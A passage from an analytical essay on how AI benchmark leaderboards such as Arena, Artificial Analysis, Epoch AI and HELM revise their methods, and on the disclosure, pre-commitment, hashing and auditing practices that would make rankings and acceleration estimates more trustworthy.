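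Anthropic's own version of the index combines internal and public benchmarks (*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* outlines the method). This version was the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

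The choice of models affects this estimate considerably. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Across all of METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

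The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. Suppose the best model's annual gain on coding tests rises from 10 points to 30 after October 2025, while its annual gain on knowledge tests stays at 10. An index that weights the two equally rises by 10 points a year before that date and 20 after it. If coding has a weight of 25%, the annual gain increases only from 10 points to 15. Each new model still ranks above its predecessor under both sets of weights, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the rate of progress is constant.

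Saturation makes the slope even less certain, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In the index's formula, a rise from 96% to 98% on a benchmark reflects as much added capability as a rise from 50% to 67%. Wrong answer keys for just two of 100 questions could therefore hide a large improvement.

METR had better evidence than the index, but Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was likely about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can check the arithmetic behind the public part of that conclusion but have to trust METR's judgment on the rest.

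Even a perfect index could not show what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have bought more computing power for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling computing power for experiments speeds up progress by 37% without extra labour.

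Developers can also measure progress without benchmarks. Kaplan's article publishes the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on this loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Loss avoids disputes about graders and saturated tests, although it still depends on which text a company uses. More seriously, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a limit on loss while its models became much more capable during that stage.

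Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the risk that the acceleration threshold addresses, but outsiders would need access to the company to verify them.

### Can rank affect safety indirectly?

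Leaderboards can influence policy through claims about how far one group of models is behind another. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index nearly tripled the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight GLM-5.3, so someone arguing about export controls or limits on open models could cite either the old gap or the new one.

Expressing the gap in months requires an estimate of how fast scores are rising. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro led China's Qwen3.7-Max by 8.1 points. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the gap equaled about seven months of progress. At twice that pace, it would equal three and a half months. Another method, which doesn't depend on the trend, is to find the first American model with a similar score. Gemini 3 Pro reached Qwen3.7-Max's level in November 2025, six months before Qwen3.7-Max was released.

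The same data suggest that openness explained little of this gap. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, scored half a point lower than Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba offers only through its own service.

Rank might also put pressure on companies to release models sooner. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, but no later model in its data led for much more than three months. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and waiting two weeks for the result could use up about a seventh of a three-month lead. Companies care about rank, since they cite it in announcements and Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on Arena. This evidence makes the pressure plausible, but it doesn't show that any company cut its safety testing short to gain a place. If one did, it might be reacting partly to a maintainer's choice of method, because a new method can erase a lead within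 days, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

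## What should maintainers fix in advance and disclose?

Maintainers should set the dates and rules for revising a leaderboard before they see the results that a revision will affect. After each revision, they should publish enough data for outsiders to separate the effect of the new method from real changes in the models. Arena, Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and HELM all disclose a good deal after a change, but none appears to publish a timetable for revisions.

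### How sound revisions can bias a ranking

Revising a leaderboard only after surprising results can bias its ranking, even if every change "stands on its own merits", as Artificial Analysis wrote of its recent changes when it released version 4.3 of its index in September 2026. Critics of that month's revisions warned of this bias, and a simple example shows how large it can be.

Suppose models X and Y are equally good, but the maintainer expects X to lead. Any reasonable set of tests slightly favours one model and is equally likely to favour either. If the maintainer never revises the tests, X leads half the time. If they switch once to a new, equally reasonable set when Y comes out ahead, X leads 75% of the time. Allowing a second switch if Y is still ahead raises this to 87.5%.

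Revising the tests after a surprising result can also hide a real difference. Suppose Y is the better model and each set of tests independently has a 70% chance of ranking it first. If maintainers are surprised whenever Y comes first and revise the tests once in response, Y ends up first only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

Pre-registration guards against this. Medical researchers publicly state a trial's main outcome measure before they have results, so they can't switch to whichever measure looks best. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, two did. Other things changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

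If a surprising result points to a real fault, the maintainer should check the whole test, not just the part that produced the surprise. Suppose a test of 200 questions has 20 wrong answer keys, ten that mark model X's correct answers wrong and ten that do the same to model Y. A maintainer who rechecks only the questions that X failed will make ten valid corrections and raise X's score by five percentage points, but will miss the errors that lowered Y's score, giving X an unfair advantage.

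### Dates, retirement rules and weights

The simplest thing for maintainers to fix in advance is the release date of each new version. Artificial Analysis has released nine versions of its index in 2026, at irregular intervals. In 2025, one version lasted nearly six months and the next lasted a day. If revisions came out on fixed quarterly dates, nobody would have to wonder whether a particular model's score had prompted one.

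Publishing the date of a method change months ahead is more practical than banning changes around major launches. Arena added new language models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google on six different days in September 2026. A maintainer that froze its method for a week before and after each of those days could have changed it only from 13 to 15 September. A launch may still fall close to a date published in advance, but the maintainer won't have timed the change around it. Showing the old and new ranks side by side for the first month would also protect a model that launched just before the change.

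Maintainers need a numerical rule for when to retire saturated tests, such as when the five best models all score above 95%. Without one, they can drop a test too early or keep it too long. Jiang and colleagues give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a safety benchmark that could no longer separate versions of GPT by 2023 but remained in wide use after 2024. Epoch AI already uses numerical limits for a related purpose. It calculates a model's score in a field such as mathematics only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the relevant tests.

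Maintainers can keep running a test after removing it from an index. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models, though it dropped the test from its index in June. This keeps a record for weaker models, which the test may still tell apart.

Weights are harder to fix in advance because the maintainer has usually run a new test on many models before adding it. The maintainer could ask someone who hasn't seen the results to set the weight based on what the index is supposed to measure, or commit to a simple rule, such as equal weights for every category.

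### Fixing a plan without revealing it

Advance notice can help developers game a test. If a maintainer announces in March that it will add a public benchmark in June, developers have three months to tune their models to it. Notice is less risky for private tests, but even a description of the tasks helps developers tune their models.

A maintainer can commit to a plan and keep it secret by publishing its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 converts a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically construct a second file that produces the same string. If the maintainer publishes the hash in March and the plan in June, anyone can hash the plan and confirm that it hasn't changed since March.

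The same method works for private questions. The maintainer publishes a hash of the test when it starts using it and releases the questions when it retires them. The maintainer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because someone could otherwise guess the contents of a short file. For example, an answer key for ten four-option questions has only about a million possible versions, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match.

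Hashing each question separately lets maintainers replace some questions without revealing the rest. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its test of difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed across the four difficulty tiers. Separate hashes would have let outsiders confirm that the roughly 200 other problems were unchanged.

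A hash doesn't prove that the questions are good, that the maintainer used them, or that no developer saw them. A dishonest maintainer could publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the one with the most convenient result. Maintainers therefore need to commit to a single plan or reveal every plan they hash.

### Fixing broken tests between dates

A fixed schedule could leave a broken test in place for months, so maintainers need a rule for emergencies. A reasonable rule would allow an immediate repair if the problem would be considered a fault no matter which model it hurt. The maintainer would have to check the whole test, apply the repair to every model and publish the reason. Someone who hasn't seen how the repair changes the rankings should approve it.

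Epoch AI came close to this with FrontierMath. On 11 May, it warned readers in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It left the scores unchanged until people had checked the flagged problems, then released the corrected version on 12 June. The page showed faulty scores for that month, but readers knew about the problem, and Epoch AI avoided changing the ranks twice.

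An emergency rule can become a loophole if the maintainer calls every inconvenient result an emergency. Maintainers can guard against this by publishing each year how many emergency repairs they made and which models gained from them. If the same company's models gain every time, outsiders will have reason to ask how the maintainer finds faults in the leaderboard.

### Private testing and removals

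Singh and colleagues proposed five rules for Arena after their study of private testing. Arena would:

- publish every score permanently, including those of private variants;
- limit how many variants a company can test, for example to three at a time;
- remove models equally from the proprietary, open-weight and open-source groups, for example the lowest 30% of each;
- choose matchups that reduce uncertainty fastest;
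- list every model that it removes.

The first rule would be the most effective, because a developer gains nothing from picking its best score if readers can see the others. Arena could address developers' possible concern that published scores reveal their plans by using code names and withholding the scores until the final model is public.

The limit of three variants should cover a whole release cycle. Otherwise, a company could test three at a time, nine times in a row, for a total of 27. If the variants were identical and each received 3,000 votes, the best score would exceed the true score by about 5 points on average with three variants and 13 points with 27.

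Removing open and proprietary models at equal rates would be fair to the two groups but not always to individual models. If the open models are weaker overall, Arena would remove some proprietary models that beat the open ones it kept. It might serve readers better to base removal on how much additional votes for a model would improve the ranking.

Arena now points to a public list of retired models, in line with the fifth proposal. It still doesn't publish all private scores, and Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models.

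### Changelogs and OpenAI's edited launch figures

A changelog should number and date each version, and state what changed and why. Epoch AI has recorded even routine software updates to FrontierMath this way. Artificial Analysis also lists its changes by version, but for versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0 it says only that it updated the weights, without giving them. It also doesn't keep its old leaderboards online, according to the blogger datamager, who had to recover them from the Internet Archive.

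OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra shows what can happen without a changelog. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI published the page on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back with different figures. Archived copies preserve the earlier figures.

| Test | Model | First archived copy | Later that afternoon | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
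| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

On FrontierMath, Fable led Sol by almost five points in the first copy, apparently trailed it by 2.5 points that afternoon and tied with it a day later. Astra stayed at 97.6% throughout. These scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, which fits Epoch AI's figures for the size of the corrected Tier 4. If there were 41 problems, Fable went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then to 34, so the order depended on a handful of problems.

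Some of the changes were unfavorable to Astra. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI raised Fable's score from 56.6% to 58.1%. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. It also explained that Sol's higher ExploitBench score came from a reasoning level customers can't buy.

These explanations are plausible, but readers of the page could not tell that the figures had changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that last-minute changes are common before a launch, and that companies should report what changed in the test when they revise a score. A line such as "Fable 5.1: 36 to 32 correct, new run with different settings" would have been enough.

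### Bridge runs and what they cost

A changelog lists what changed but not how the change affected the ranks. To show the effect, the maintainer has to do a bridge run, which scores the same models under the old and new methods. Without one, an index can lose its history. Globaia, whose website charts AI progress since 2023, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November 2026 because version 5 covered only the newest models. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this with its Progress Index, which uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale.

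The cost of a bridge run depends on what has changed. New weights require only a new calculation. A new grader can mark stored answers, so the maintainer doesn't have to run the models again. New tests and harnesses are more expensive. Under version 5, the ten highest-scoring models cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task. At the highest rate, running ten models on 200 more tasks would cost about $26,000. A company like Arena could afford this, but a university group might not. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warns that academic laboratories already struggle to reproduce developers' results.

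A maintainer can save money by rerunning only what the change affects. When Epoch AI corrected one faulty Tier 4 problem, it reran just that problem on every model that had scored above 10%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Only two settings of GPT-5.2 solved it. Models that scored 10% or lower could not gain the point because Epoch AI didn't rerun them, but few of them would have solved such a hard problem.

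For the larger correction in June, Epoch AI ran a selection of notable models on the new version and kept the old scores online. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. A maintainer can learn how a correction affects scores and rankings only by running the same models on both versions.

When a model has only an old FrontierMath score, Epoch AI adjusts that score for the Capabilities Index. Because 43% of the old problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had errors, Epoch treats 57% as the highest possible score, so a model that scored 40% counts as having scored about 70%. This adjustment requires no new runs, but it assumes that the faulty problems hurt every model equally, which a bridge run can test.

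Some old models can't be rerun because their developers have withdrawn them. The maintainer should therefore do the bridge run while both generations of models are available and mark any model it had to leave out.

### Ranks under other weights

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, recommends varying the weights, scaling and choice of indicators, then reporting how far each country's rank moves. An AI leaderboard could do the same by printing a range next to each rank, such as "2nd (1st to 5th under other reasonable weights)".

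The maintainer can skew the results by choosing which alternative weights count as "reasonable", so it should publish that set in advance too. It can also publish every component score so that readers can choose their own weights. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a plan to let users select their own subset of benchmarks, and the institute now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

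### Results for every question

If maintainers publish item-level data, meaning each model's result on every question, outsiders can find faulty questions, recalculate the ranks without any group of tasks, and test whether two models really differ. Jiang and colleagues argue that AI evaluation can't become a science without such data, and have started a public repository for it called OpenEval. They demonstrate item-level analysis with HELM's data, including results from 72 models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They could do this only because Stanford had published HELM's results for each question.

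One model is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the American professional guidelines for exams. Under these guidelines, test developers have experts review each question and try it on a representative sample before using it. If they report a single total, they should provide evidence that the questions measure one thing. They also watch for questions that suddenly become easier. Suppose 30% of older models solved each of several questions. If 80% of newer models solve one of them but only 50% solve each of the others, that one may have leaked.

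AI benchmarks rarely meet such standards. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 of them against 46 good practices and found that most didn't report statistical significance or make their results easy to reproduce. Launch documents can be worse. Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on Astra didn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

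A maintainer that keeps its test questions private can still give each one a random label and publish which models got it right. Outsiders could then run nearly all the statistical checks, though they couldn't judge whether an answer key was wrong. The maintainer should shuffle the labels, because a developer that could match them to its own records would learn which of its answers were correct.

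Maintainers who keep a test private can still publish a sample of its questions. Artificial Analysis publishes part of AA-Omniscience and has adjusted the sample so that models perform about the same on the public and private questions. When maintainers retire a private test, they can release all of it.

### Funding and early access

Readers also need to know who pays the maintainer and who has seen the test. Epoch AI's *Funders* is the most detailed funding disclosure among the four maintainers. It lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

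Maintainers should disclose who funds a benchmark and who can see its questions. Epoch AI did not make this clear when it introduced FrontierMath. Its later post, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them and can see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI now promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It could go further by reporting scores on the holdout questions separately. With only 50 questions, the margin of error for a model that solves half of them is about ±14 points, so comparing those scores with scores on the other questions would reveal only a large advantage from access.

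Artificial Analysis and Arena sell services to the companies they rank. In *Artificial Analysis*, a Latent Space interview, one of the company's founders said that "you can't pay us for better results". That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. To help them check, maintainers should list the developers that pay them, how many private tests each bought, and whether each saw its score before publication. Maintainers should also disclose their investors. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis.

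The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which compared countries' business regulations, shows how much trust a maintainer can lose. Chile moved between 25th and 57th place over about a decade. In 2018, researchers at the Center for Global Development recalculated the ranking with a constant method and found that changes in the method explained most of Chile's recent fall. The bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile but later said he had seen no sign of manipulation.

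In a later, more serious case, investigators hired by the bank reported in 2021 that its leaders had pressured staff over China's rank in the 2018 edition. Staff first simulated changes in the method, then altered some of the data, which moved China from 85th to 78th. The bank ended the ranking. Publishing the method didn't prevent this, because the people who applied it answered to officials with an interest in the result.

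### How four maintainers compare

| Practice | Arena | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision dates fixed in advance | No | No | No, but warned of FrontierMath's errors a month ahead | No |
| Retiring old tests | Not applicable to votes | Case by case | Keeps them, with less influence as scores near 100% | Starts a new leaderboard |
| Weights | Fitted to votes; equal for agent signals | Set by hand and published | Estimated from results | Equal |
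| Changelog | Dated, usually with reasons | Numbered, but early entries omit weights | Numbered and dated for FrontierMath | Numbered releases |
| Bridge runs | Recalculated scores promised for two changes in 2026 | Regrades old answers; new tests cover fewer models | Old and new FrontierMath scores for notable models | Old releases stay online |
| Ranks under other weights | By category, and with or without style control | Scores for each test | Separate indices for three fields | Scores for each test |
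| Item-level data | A fraction of the votes | Samples of some private tests | Open data on scores, but private FrontierMath questions | Results for each question |
| Funding and early access | Sells tests to ranked companies; private scores unpublished | Sells subscriptions and private tests | Names large donors and clients | University and research funding |

Epoch AI documents its changes and funding best, and HELM publishes the most detailed results. HELM can do this partly because it uses mostly public questions, which developers can train on. All four maintainers are weakest at making commitments in advance. None of the three with private data appears to publish hashes of it, although hashes are easy to compute and don't reveal the questions.

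### Would outside auditors help?

An auditor could inspect what the public can't see by comparing the private questions with their hash, rerunning the scoring code, checking that the changelog is complete and counting the private tests. This would mostly answer the objection that private tests depend on trust.

It is hard to find an independent funder for an audit. OpenAI paid Epoch AI for work on the 2026 FrontierMath data audit, even though OpenAI's models compete on the test. The rankings barely changed, so there is no sign that the audit favoured OpenAI, but a neutral funder would have been better. Maintainers could contribute to a shared fund that assigns the auditors, so no maintainer chooses its own auditor.

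Each auditor with access to the questions also adds a risk of leaks. A yearly audit by one firm, using a random sample of questions, would limit that risk. Audits work best as a supplement to public data, since a yearly auditor won't catch a score that changes for only a few hours.

### A model change notice

The following notice is for an invented leaderboard, the Example Index, which replaces one test and one grader.

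| Item | Example Index, version 3.0, 1 July |
|---|---|
| What changed | Research Tasks (400 private tasks, weight 30%) replaces General Exam (30%). A new grader marks Documents (30%). Coding (40%) stays the same. |
| Why | The four best models all scored above 95% on General Exam, which triggers the retirement rule published on 1 March. |
| What we fixed in advance | We announced the date on 1 March and published hashes of the plan and the private tasks on 1 June. We made no changes after seeing scores. |
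| Bridge run | We scored 40 models under both versions, at a cost of $32,000. Six models are missing because their developers had withdrawn them. |
| Effect on first place | Birch overtakes Alder because of Research Tasks, where it scored 52% and Alder scored 40%. Its overall lead is 2.7 ± 3.1 points, so we treat them as tied. |
| Other weights | Alder would lead if Coding had more than 59% of the weight and the other two tests shared the rest equally. |
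| Data | Results for every task are online under random labels. We will release the tasks when we retire them. Version 2.4 stays online. |
| Funding and access | The developers of Alder and Birch each paid us for two private tests this year. No developer saw Research Tasks before today. |

| Model | Version 2.4 | Old tests, new grader | Version 3.0 | Rank before and after | Rank with Coding at 30% to 60% |
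|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 69.7 | 70.0 | 52.9 | 1 → 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Birch | 69.4 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 2 → 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Cedar | 66.4 | 67.0 | 51.7 | 3 → 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Dogwood | 62.9 | 63.2 | 43.4 | 4 → 4 | 4 |

The third column shows the effect of the new grader alone, which raised three models' scores slightly and did not change the order. The swap at the top therefore comes from the new test. All four scores fell by 13.8 to 19.5 points, although none of the models got worse.
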